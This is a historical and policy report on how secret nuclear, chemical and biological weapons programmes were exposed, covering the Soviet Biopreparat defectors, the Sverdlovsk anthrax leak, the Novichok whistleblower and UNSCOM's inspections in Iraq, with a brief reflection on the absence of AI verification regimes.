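# How covert weapons and AI programmes come to light: defectors, whistleblowers, changes of government and inspection

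## What it means to detect a hidden programme

Several states have developed nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in secret, some after signing treaties that forbid it. Iraq and Libya sought nuclear weapons while they were members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the treaty, in force since 1970, all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme after joining the convention that bans such weapons. Outsiders learned of these programmes, usually late, when a scientist fled abroad, a technician went to a newspaper, a new ruler opened the files, or inspectors took measurements that did not match what the state had told them.

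Arms control negotiators need to know which of these routes to rely on, since treaty members who can cheat unnoticed have little reason to comply. The same question now applies to AI, because some people fear that states or companies will hide powerful AI development as states once hid weapons. If insiders reveal most secret programmes, negotiators should think hard about how to protect them, but access and sensors matter more if inspectors and satellites find most programmes.

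A covert programme is weapons or AI development that a state or company hides from those entitled or determined to know of it. The definition includes those who are determined but not entitled to know, because secrecy does not always break a rule. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a study of nuclear inspections in four countries, points out that South Africa's covert programme was legal in the sense that the country built its six nuclear bombs before it joined the NPT.

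### Insiders, new governments and outside checks

An insider is anyone who knows about a programme directly from working in it or for it, such as a physicist who designs a warhead or an electrician who wires the building. A defector is an insider who leaves his country and gives what he knows to another government. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Soviet biological weapons institute, defected to Britain in 1989. A whistleblower reports activity to the public or an authority because he thinks it is wrong or dangerous. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at an Israeli nuclear plant, had also left his country, but he was a whistleblower because he told his story to a British newspaper in 1986 rather than to a foreign government. A recruited source secretly works for a foreign intelligence service, as did the people who passed secrets to Moscow from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort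 to build the atomic bomb.

A change of government can mean a new leader, a negotiated transition or the fall of a regime. Any of these can bring in rulers who are able to reveal what their predecessors hid. After Romania's 1989 revolution, for example, the new government told nuclear inspectors that the old regime had reprocessed a small amount of plutonium in 1985 without declaring it.

External verification covers all checks made from outside a programme: declarations, inspections, sampling, satellites and other remote monitoring. One example is the 1992 laboratory analysis that contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium. States also monitor each other without permission, chiefly with satellites and intercepted signals. Arms controllers call this national technical means.

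Real cases mix these categories, so a few rules help to classify them. Recruited scientists and stolen documents count as insider sources, since someone with access had to take the documents. Satellite images and intercepted telephone calls count as external sources. When officials talk because a new ruler has told them to, the case counts as a change of government, even though the officials are insiders. When an exile group or newspaper publishes a secret, the classification depends on where it got the information.

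### Who inspects what

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. Each state then declares all its nuclear material and facilities, and the agency checks the declaration. In its overview of safeguards, the IAEA describes this work as largely accountancy. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's reports, measure the nuclear material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. Routine inspections cover only the points through which nuclear material is expected to flow. If the agency finds a state's information inadequate, it can request a special inspection, which may go further.

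The IAEA has always had the legal power to look beyond the material that states report, because the diplomats who drafted its standard agreement rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to that material. For two decades, though, inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites, one site at a time, and they missed the Iraqi weapons programme that came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. According to *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, neither the IAEA nor the broader international community had definitively located a covert nuclear programme before that year. This is more accurate for inspectors than for intelligence services, since the United States had ended a secret nuclear effort in Taiwan in 1988 with the help of a recruited source.

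Iraq changed how the IAEA inspects. In the early 1990s, the agency's board confirmed that inspectors should check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives them more means to do so. A state that adopts the Protocol must provide information about its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and about related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours when they are already inspecting that site. They can also take environmental samples away from declared locations, which can reveal enrichment or reprocessing because both leave traces that are hard to clean up.

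No state has to accept the Protocol. For 2024, the IAEA counted 182 states with comprehensive agreements in force, of which 137 also had the Protocol. It could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. In another 61, it could conclude this only about the material that the state had declared. By June 2026, the number of states with both agreements had reached 140, according to a statement by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna.

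A nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 shows why that choice matters. It does not include Saudi acceptance of the Additional Protocol, Geo News reported in *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026), although the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said other measures in preparation would come close. Inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared nuclear sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. The short notice would not help inspectors who suspected a building they had no right to enter.

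Inspectors can also lose access they once had. Arab News, in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, reported that inspectors had not returned to Iran's key nuclear facilities since the war of June 2025, and that the IAEA could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted declared material.

The inspectorate for chemical weapons is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which began work in 1997 when the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. Its routine inspections cover declared facilities. The convention's *Article IX* also gives members an unusually strong power, the challenge inspection, which lets any member demand an inspection of any facility or location in another member state. The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team reaches the point of entry, and it may shield secrets unrelated to chemical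 weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote, within 12 hours of receiving the request, that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope.

The weak point is that a government has to request an investigation, because the OPCW's staff cannot open one on their own initiative, as the director-general reminded the council in a statement published by the OPCW (2025). Member states have told the staff at successive review conferences to stay ready for a challenge inspection, yet as of 2020 no state had requested one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up a question that Paul Walker of the environmental organisation Green Cross International raised after American-led missile strikes on Syria in 2018. He asked why the United States had not sent inspectors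 if it knew enough about the chemical sites to bomb them. One plausible reason is that Article IX obliges the requesting state to supply the information behind its suspicion, and an intelligence service may not want to reveal how it got that information.

Syria later gave inspectors access because a new government had replaced Bashar al-Assad's. With the new government's help, the OPCW visited more than 20 locations in the year from March 2025 and collected over 6,000 documents, according to the transcript in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

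The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. Talks on a binding protocol to strengthen it began in the 1990s and halted in 2001. A working group of member states, which decides by consensus, has taken up the subject again since 2022 and will hold its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026 (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). By the end of August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the passages on verification that delegates were still settling concern what future discussions of verification might cover. Success in December would therefore lead to more talks rather than to inspections.

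There is no arms control treaty for AI. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but the convention does not provide for inspections. No state has an international duty to declare its AI projects, and no inspectorate exists to check whether a declaration is false. A government that suspects a secret project abroad has to rely on its own intelligence services and on what insiders choose to disclose.

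### What instruments can find without help

Treaty rights matter only once somebody knows where to look, and some secret activities are much easier to see from a distance than others. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), by an American expert committee, quantifies the difference. It measures production in "significant quantities", the IAEA's term for the amount of material it considers enough for a first bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium).

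A reactor that makes ten significant quantities of plutonium a year gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and infrared sensors on satellites can detect that. Making ten significant quantities of enriched uranium requires roughly 10,000 gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes. These fit into about 10,000 square metres and draw some 300 kilowatts, about as much as many large commercial buildings. Finished weapons are harder still to find. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them, and even without shielding, their radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres.

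Accountancy can also miss hidden material, especially when the total stock is large. Suppose that a state owns 100 tonnes of weapons material and that inspectors can estimate the total to within 2 tonnes either way. The committee calculated that the state could leave 0.4 tonnes out of its declaration and have a 94 per cent chance of escaping statistical detection. For plutonium, 0.4 tonnes is fifty significant quantities. States with smaller stocks could hide much less. The committee thought that Russia and the United States could each hide enough material for several hundred weapons in this way, and India, Israel or Pakistan enough for one or two at most.

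The committee concluded that human sources are the surest way to locate a hidden store of weapons or material, and it discussed ways to encourage citizens to report violations, an idea known as societal verification. But for secret production, it named national technical means as the principal source of evidence. These are expert judgements from 2005 about what ought to work, and they are not based on a count of past cases. They suggest that the value of an insider depends on what the state is hiding, because technical means may detect a reactor but would miss a warehouse.

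### Four stages of disclosure

"Detection" is a loose word for a process that can take years and is usefully divided into four stages. Suspicion means somebody outside the state has reason to think it is hiding something. Identification means they know what the activity is. Location means they know where it takes place, which is often an undeclared site. This is a facility that the state did not report, although a treaty or resolution required it to. Proof is evidence strong enough to convince people who have no reason to trust the accuser that a violation occurred.

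An invented case shows how different sources can each supply part of the evidence. A country has promised not to enrich uranium. Foreign customs officers notice from trade records that one of its dairy equipment firms has ordered several times more vacuum pumps than it could use, and they report their suspicion to their government. Months later an engineer from the firm, whom an intelligence service has recruited, identifies the activity by explaining that the pumps are for centrifuges. He has never seen the centrifuges and doesn't know where they are, because his managers tell each worker only what his task requires, a practice known as compartmentation. But he knows that the lorries leave in the morning and are back by dinner. Analysts search satellite images for large new buildings within half a day's drive and find a warehouse with a power line far bigger than it should need. Inspectors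 obtain access and wipe the surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory finds particles of enriched uranium on the cloths.

The inspectors, the satellite analysts and the engineer's handlers could each claim to have uncovered this programme. The public would probably credit the inspectors, because their findings appear in an open report, while the intelligence service would say nothing about the engineer while he was in danger. The published history of a case can therefore understate what insiders contributed. The order of events also varies. Analysts sometimes photograph a suspicious building years before anyone can tell them what happens inside, and sometimes a strong and widely shared suspicion turns out to be wrong.

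### Five questions for every case

Cases as different as a Soviet laboratory and a Libyan centrifuge purchase become comparable if one puts the same questions to each.

1. How many people knew? A programme with thousands of workers offers many more chances of a leak than one with fifty, though compartmentation can leave most of the thousands with little to tell.
2. What did outsiders already have? A defector who confirms what satellites have shown for years has done something useful, but he has not discovered the programme.
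3. What did the new source add? It may be a first suspicion, a name for a known building, an address or a document.
4. What confirmed it? Corroboration is support from a source that does not depend on the first, so two exiles who repeat the same rumour count as one source between them.
5. What followed? A true report can lead to inspections, sanctions, a quiet diplomatic demand or nothing at all, and a false one can help to start a war.

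The hardest question to answer is usually what information outsiders already had. Governments keep intelligence files closed for decades, and officials who ignored a warning have reasons to say later that they knew all along.

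## Soviet biological weapons and the defectors of 1989 and 1992

The Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme when it became one of the first countries to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Its leaders had ordered the expansion by secret decree a year earlier, hoping that genetic engineering would produce germs better suited to warfare than natural ones. In 1973 they created Biopreparat, an association of institutes and factories whose civilian work on medicines and vaccines served as cover.

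According to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, the whole Soviet programme employed about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians at 40 to 50 facilities. Iraq's biological programme had about 500. Roughly 30,000 of the Soviet staff worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the Ministry of Defence and 10,000 for the agriculture ministry, which developed diseases of crops and livestock. Smithson has interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists, but much of this count comes from the memoir of Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992. Many Biopreparat plants also made real veterinary and pharmaceutical products, some for export, so there was an innocent explanation for their fermenters.

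Recruits accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs and found it odd that they could not discuss their work with the laboratory next door. The best of them signed secrecy papers and moved up through four levels of clearance. At the second level, they heard that their research would help defend the country against an aggressive American programme. One scientist vomited within minutes of this briefing. At the third level, they learned that the work was offensive, and at the fourth they received details of particular weapons.

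Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviet biological weapons programme was even more secret than the nuclear one because it broke a treaty. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions. Scientists who objected had no free press or independent parliament to go to, and they feared what would happen to them if they resigned. The first high-level defection came sixteen years after Biopreparat was founded.

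### What outsiders had before 1989

The Soviet army tested anthrax, plague and smallpox on animals on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, one of the main Soviet biological weapons sites. American analysts had been looking at the island since the 1950s. Wartime German files named it as a germ weapons test site, and aerial pictures taken in 1957 confirmed that it had a guarded military facility. In a 1965 report, US analysts still declined to call it a biological test site because the test grids looked small and ill-defined, the airstrip was basic, and people lived on another island three miles away. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency called it only a "candidate" site.

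By the 1980s, US intelligence had identified at least seven military facilities as part of a Soviet biological weapons programme, and analysts agreed that Soviet scientists were trying to engineer pathogens. The analysts were right but persuaded few people. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, later said that the estimates had gone beyond the evidence too often to have much credibility. Satellites could not supply the missing evidence. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, one of the largest anthrax plants, the bunkers were recognisable from above, but nothing about the other buildings showed their purpose.

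### Sverdlovsk and the tainted meat

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military complex in the Urals city of Sverdlovsk, and killed at least 68 people. Émigrés raised the first suspicion. That October a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a brief report of a germ accident, and a Soviet émigré told the CIA that 40 to 60 people had died. The agency thought this was too little evidence to establish a weapons accident. More detailed reports early in 1980 prompted American analysts to go back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound.

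Moscow replied in March 1980 that people had eaten meat from animals with anthrax. US intelligence dismissed this, but some Western scientists found it believable for another decade. The most prominent was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing campaigner against biological weapons, whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence.

Meselson had good reasons to doubt that a leak of airborne spores had caused the outbreak. Textbooks said that anthrax took five to seven days to appear, yet new patients arrived over six weeks. He recalled in a Statecraft interview, *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, that a cloud of spores passes once, whereas bad meat can sit in a refrigerator and infect people later. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. An American physicist living in the city noticed nothing unusual.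 The CIA's reports from Soviet doctors were mostly second-hand. Washington had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, and investigations in which Meselson took part did not support the accusation.

In April 1988 three senior Soviet physicians toured American scientific institutions with autopsy photographs and case figures to support their government's denials. They said that 96 people had caught anthrax and 64 had died, and they blamed a batch of badly sterilised bone meal sold as animal feed. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson (1988) called their account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks and urged an objective review of the American version. He has since said that he was only passing on what the Russians told him, but he had endorsed the account in his own words.

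Some details fitted an airborne cloud better than contaminated meat. Almost a third of the supposed intestinal cases were workers at one ceramics factory in the south of the city. The physicians attributed this to a delivery of infected carcasses. Meselson had noticed in 1980 that four villages with sick animals lay in a straight line, and he thought a highway might be the reason.

Meselson reached Sverdlovsk only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. His wife, the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, went from door to door asking bereaved families where the dead had lived and worked. The team also saw autopsy slides with the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military compound past the ceramics factory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had fallen ill further along the same line, which matched the wind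 direction shortly before the outbreak. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson and his colleagues concluded that an aerosol from the facility had caused the deaths. Rediscovered studies from the 1950s had shown that inhaled spores can take weeks to make someone ill, which explained the late cases.

The leak alone did not prove that there was a weapons programme. Meselson estimated that a gram or less had escaped, which could have come from the defensive research that the convention allows. American specialists thought it must have been pounds. People from the programme later revealed that the leak happened because maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter on a vent at an anthrax production plant.

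### Pasechnik's account and the Kremlin's reply

Vladimir Pasechnik, director of the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Saxon (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*, writes that he gave Western intelligence its first glimpse of Biopreparat as a network. According to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, he described secret laboratories under commercial cover where several thousand people worked on plague, smallpox, Marburg virus and other diseases.

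Analysts already suspected the military laboratories. Pasechnik revealed that a supposedly civilian organisation was doing much of the work, on a huge scale. He also overturned a British and American assumption that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological weapons. He knew how the programme had begun only from what friends in the Academy of Sciences had told him.

Internal papers released by Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show that Soviet officials, expecting questions, decided in December 1989 to keep to the tainted-meat story. In January the Foreign Ministry proposed slightly more openness in a draft sent to 15 people. Defence minister Dmitri Yazov objected that sharing information with the Americans would contradict everything Moscow had claimed, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

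The British and American governments also kept the matter quiet. President George H. W. Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta about five weeks after the defection and did not raise it. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Gorbachev a letter with a selective history of the programme. Hoffman concludes from the letter that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to foreigners.

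How much Gorbachev already knew is uncertain. Hoffman finds his role before that date unclear, but Smithson, relying on Alibek, writes that in 1987 Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar plan for new agents and factories. Bush raised the subject with Gorbachev in June. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

### The visits to Biopreparat

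British and American teams made their first visits in January 1991, after long negotiations. The Politburo had approved a plan to show them only scrubbed facilities, staff had memorised cover stories, and any incriminating equipment that could be moved had been hidden. Gorbachev had stipulated in a separate document that weapons work should resume once the visitors had left.

Western experts visited seven sites between 1991 and 1994, including Pasechnik's old institute. They found things that their hosts could neither remove nor explain away: chambers for testing aerosols with explosives, unusual milling machines, buildings hardened against attack, and far stricter containment than the work described to them would need. Their hosts told them about research with smallpox, and the visitors concluded that the account they were given of plague research was false. The visits supported Pasechnik's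 description and deepened Western suspicion, but the experts saw no weapons, and Moscow could still deny everything.

The sites on the list belonged to the civilian side of the programme, and Russia has never let outsiders into the core biological laboratories of its Ministry of Defence. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement that provided for further visits and was meant to extend them to military sites. The visits never reached those sites and ended in 1994. Smithson blames Britain and the United States for applying too little political and economic pressure.

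### Yeltsin's admission and Alibek's testimony

The denials stopped for a time because the government changed. Boris Yeltsin, who took over in Moscow when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, and he believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about it. In February 1992 he told Bush privately that the American accusations were correct. He banned the programme by decree in April and made his admission public in May. In September a deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, said that the country had run an offensive programme until March 1992, in violation of the convention. Governments rarely confess falsely to breaking a treaty, so these admissions were stronger evidence than anything the visitors had found.

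Yeltsin did not control the people who kept the programme secret. Military leaders had asked Alibek and other senior scientists for reports to support the case for continuing it in secret, and Yeltsin complained that his own experts had tried to stop him learning the truth. Russia officially declared in 1992 that the Soviet programme had never achieved anything of military significance, and its diplomats soon went back to blaming tainted meat for the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. In 1998 a general at the defence ministry was still denying that the military had caused the outbreak.

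Alibek left for the United States in 1992, after 17 years in Biopreparat. In *Biohazard*, he writes that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of its activities. Pasechnik had run one research institute, whereas Alibek had helped direct the whole organisation. Alibek could describe how factories would switch to wartime production, which engineered strains were ready for use, and how the armed forces meant to use them. Smallpox and plague, for example, were to go into long-range missiles aimed at cities.

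By his own account, his first debriefers were mainly interested in quantities, and a US Army scientist dismissed his description of engineered pathogens as "sheer fantasy". Officials began to believe him only after a veteran of the old American weapons programme joined the debriefings. Serguei Popov, another Biopreparat scientist who emigrated, said that American intelligence waited eight years to question him and then asked little about his past work.

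The public learned about this late. More than three years after Pasechnik arrived, The Spectator (1993) wrote that the British press had never before mentioned his name.

### Which of Alibek's claims hold up

Alibek and Pasechnik had held different posts and defected to different countries, but they agreed on the main point, that Biopreparat was a weapons organisation. The Kremlin papers and Yeltsin's admission independently support their accounts. Physical evidence followed in 1995, when an American team visited Stepnogorsk, by then in independent Kazakhstan. One building held ten fermenters, each four storeys high with a capacity of 20,000 litres, and the plant could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year.

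Alibek's estimates of quantity are the most doubted part of his account. The CIA and the Pentagon concluded that he exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union made or could make each year. Smithson reports their view but adds that visitors found astonishing production capacity on site. Both views may be right, since a plant built for wartime can stand mostly idle in peacetime.

His claims about hybrid viruses are also unsettled. Smithson writes that Soviet scientists combined smallpox with Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a brain infection, and "may" have combined it with Ebola. Lev Sandakhchiev, the director of the institute concerned, admitted only to combining Venezuelan equine encephalitis with vaccinia, the much milder virus used in smallpox vaccine. The claims about engineered bacteria are better supported. Popov has described his own work on a germ that makes the body attack its own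 nerves, and Alibek remembered him presenting it at a meeting in 1989. In the 1990s other Russian scientists published research on anthrax that resisted antibiotics and a vaccine.

Alibek's account of war plans is harder to check. None of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and a co-author interviewed had the clearance to know how the armed forces would use the weapons, so they could offer only informed guesses. Alibek says he helped revise the list of agents in 1989, but the Soviet documents that could confirm this are still secret.

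He also maintained that Russia kept an offensive programme after he left. The US government has reached a similar view, and judged in 2025 that Russia was extensively modernising its old biological weapons sites. The military institutes remain closed, as do the anti-plague institutes, a network of disease laboratories that also served the weapons programme. Inspectors therefore cannot test either the American judgement or Russia's denials.

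### Mirzayanov and the Novichok agents

The same political upheaval also produced a whistleblower on chemical weapons. Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed them for the Soviet Union, and his job included hiding its work from foreign intelligence. In September 1992 he and a fellow chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in a Moscow newspaper that the institute had secretly created a new class of nerve agent, more powerful than known ones, and had continued the work while Moscow negotiated a ban on chemical weapons. The agents later became known as Novichok.

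The security service arrested him in October, and prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets. The charge lent weight to his story, because the agents could be a state secret only if they existed. His closed trial opened in January 1994, and the authorities dropped the case that March after protests at home and abroad. The press was freer in 1992 than a few years earlier, when he could hardly have published the article, but the authorities still jailed him for it.

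Mirzayanov's disclosure had little effect on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Russia signed in January 1993. The treaty bans any poison made as a weapon, but its list of chemicals that states must declare to inspectors did not include the Novichok agents. Mirzayanov moved to the United States and published their formulas in 2008. Member states added the agents to the list in 2019, a year after someone used one in England to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain.

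## Iraq after 1991: inspectors, documents and Hussein Kamel

Western visitors to Biopreparat saw only the sites that Moscow had agreed to show. Inspectors in Iraq had much stronger powers, because the country had just lost a war. In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear side, and a new inspectorate, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), took the rest. Iraq had to let their teams go anywhere in the country without notice. The embargo on Iraqi oil would last until the inspectors reported that Iraq had complied.

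Before Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, fled to Jordan in August 1995, inspectors had already built a strong case that Iraq had made biological agents. Iraq admitted to biological weapons five days before he met the inspectors. The popular account, in which Iraq fooled the inspectors for four years until Kamel told them everything, does not fit these dates.

### The engineer and the magnets

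Before the war, the IAEA regularly checked the declared reactor fuel at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium. American intelligence analysts had images of large saucer-shaped objects but could not tell what they were.

In June 1991, an Iraqi engineer who had defected after the war identified the saucers as magnets for calutrons, according to *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* by Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector. Calutrons separate uranium isotopes by sending them through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter isotopes more sharply. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few people expected to see them again.

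Iraq had cover stories ready to hide its enrichment programme. It said its plant at Tarmiya tested high-voltage transformers, and that the first calutrons the inspectors saw were scientific mass spectrometers. The second story was clever, since a calutron works on the same principle as a mass spectrometer. On 28 June 1991 an IAEA team caught up with some of the equipment at a military site near Falluja and photographed it leaving on lorries while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July. In September another team found documents on bomb design in Baghdad, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a car park for four days for refusing to return them.

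The engineer identified the activity. Without him, the inspectors might have gone on looking at calutrons without recognising them. His account didn't prove the activity, because Iraq could have dismissed it as a traitor's invention, but Iraq could not easily explain the photographs or its own design papers.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Iraq's biological programme had no equipment as easy to photograph as the giant magnets in its nuclear programme, but outsiders did suspect it. In a 1990 assessment, later released as GulfLINK's *Offensive BW Research, Development, and Acquisition* (1996), American intelligence analysts judged that Iraq had probably made large quantities of anthrax and botulinum toxin, a poison that paralyses the muscles, and had already put them into weapons.

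Iraq told UNSCOM that it had run only a small research project, with ten staff at a single site. Inspectors noticed that its list of names had senior officials and technicians but no middle managers, and concluded that Iraq was hiding people. According to Tucker, UNSCOM eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had worked on the programme.

The best evidence came from Iraq's purchases of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. UNSCOM (1995) set out the figures in April, four months before Kamel left. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year to diagnose infections. In 1988 alone, an Iraqi state purchasing agency imported nearly 39,000 kilograms, enough for almost two centuries at that rate, although the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five years. Hospitals normally buy medium in packs of a kilogram or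 less because it spoils quickly once opened, but these imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. They did not include the types hospitals use most, and the types they did include were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin.

UNSCOM could find only about 22 tonnes of the medium. Iraq said the import had been a one-off mistake and that it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it and the records after the war. Iraq had not tried to resupply those hospitals, even though it still had plenty of the same medium in storage. It produced delivery documents to support its story, then admitted that it had "recreated" them. UNSCOM also learned of further bulk purchases in 1989 and 1990, which made the claim of a one-off mistake hard to believe.

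Other purchases also suggested a biological weapons programme. Iraq had bought a spray dryer that could turn bacteria into particles of 1 to 10 microns, small enough to stay in the air and be inhaled. Iraq said it was for making a biological pesticide, but a pesticide needs heavier particles that settle on crops. A foreign supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, though Iraq denied it.

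Inspectors also doubted Iraq's claim that Al Hakam, a factory in the desert south-west of Baghdad, was an animal feed plant. The building that supposedly housed animals had costly filters on the air going in and out. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of the laboratory building, Iraq said it had lost that page.

UNSCOM concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of these materials to make biological agents. It could reach that judgement from import records, information from suppliers and the design of a factory. Insiders may have contributed more than the published reasoning shows, since Tucker mentions that governments also gave the inspectors reports from defectors. UNSCOM had not found a weapon and did not claim to have proved that one existed.

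### From the July admission to the chicken farm

Iraq's leaders wanted the embargo lifted. In late May 1995 the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, that Iraq would deal with the biological question in late June if the inspectors declared their chemical, missile and nuclear files closed. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 20 June partly met this condition. It reported that the accounting for missiles was essentially complete and that UNSCOM had a good overall picture of the chemical programme, but it repeated the charge about biological agents.

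On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. It still denied putting either agent into weapons. Inspectors who reviewed a draft of the full declaration that month noticed that it had gaps wherever an honest answer would have revealed weapons or a link to the military. They strongly suspected that Iraq had also adjusted its production figures to explain the missing growth medium. They advised Iraq not to submit the declaration, but Iraq submitted it on 4 August, still denying that it had put the agents into weapons. The next day Aziz warned that Iraq would stop cooperating unless the Security Council made progress towards lifting sanctions by 31 August.

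Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August with about thirty people. He was Saddam's cousin and son-in-law, a four-star general and the minister of industry, and for long periods he had been in charge of all the programmes that UNSCOM and the IAEA were investigating. Baram writes in *Turmoil in Iraq* that people regarded him as the second most powerful man in the regime.

UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (11 October 1995) describes what followed. On 13 August Ekeus received a letter that invited him back to Baghdad and said the government had just discovered that Kamel had been hiding information. Aziz withdrew the deadline on 14 August. On the evening of 17 August Iraq told Ekeus that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents shortly before the 1991 war.

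Over the following weeks, Iraq said it had made at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 litres of anthrax and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a poison from mouldy grain that causes liver cancer. About half of the botulinum toxin and three quarters of the anthrax had gone into munitions. The army had deployed the weapons at four locations in January 1991 and kept them there throughout the war. UNSCOM stressed that these were Iraq's figures and that it had not yet verified them.

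On 20 August, as he prepared to leave, Ekeus complained publicly that he had not received a single document. An Iraqi general then suggested that he stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that the general said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekeus's team found boxes containing more than half a million pages, along with microfiches, videotapes, computer disks and parts of banned weapons. Most of the papers concerned the nuclear programme.

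### What the inspectors knew and what they had missed

The table compares the position just before Kamel's departure with what Iraq admitted, or its documents revealed, in the weeks afterwards.

| Subject | Before 7 August 1995 | After the defection |
|---|---|---|
| Biological agents | UNSCOM had inferred production, and Iraq had admitted to two agents | More agents, and several more sites |
| Biological weapons | Inspectors suspected them and Iraq denied them | Filled bombs and missile warheads, deployed in wartime |
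| VX, a nerve agent | Iraq claimed a failed laboratory project that ended in 1988 | Industrial production, in a programme that lasted until December 1990 |
| Long-range missiles | Iraq claimed to have destroyed 89 in secret in 1991 | It had destroyed 83, and had inflated the figure to hide that it was making its own engines |
| Nuclear weapons | The IAEA knew about enrichment and bomb design | A crash programme, begun in August 1990, to make a bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards |

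Smithson credits UNSCOM with compelling Iraq to admit that it had made biological agents and that it had put them into weapons. The first claim fits the dates well, although Iraq's hope of getting the embargo lifted also contributed to the July admission. The second is only partly right. Inspectors had asked the right questions about weapons and rejected Iraq's answers, but three days before Kamel left, Iraq was still denying that it had filled any weapons with the agents.

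The inspectors had been close to clearing Iraq on VX and missiles. Ekeus had told Aziz that the remaining uncertainties in both areas were no longer significant. UNSCOM wrote in its closing account, published as *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. It had to revise favourable conclusions that it had reached largely by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

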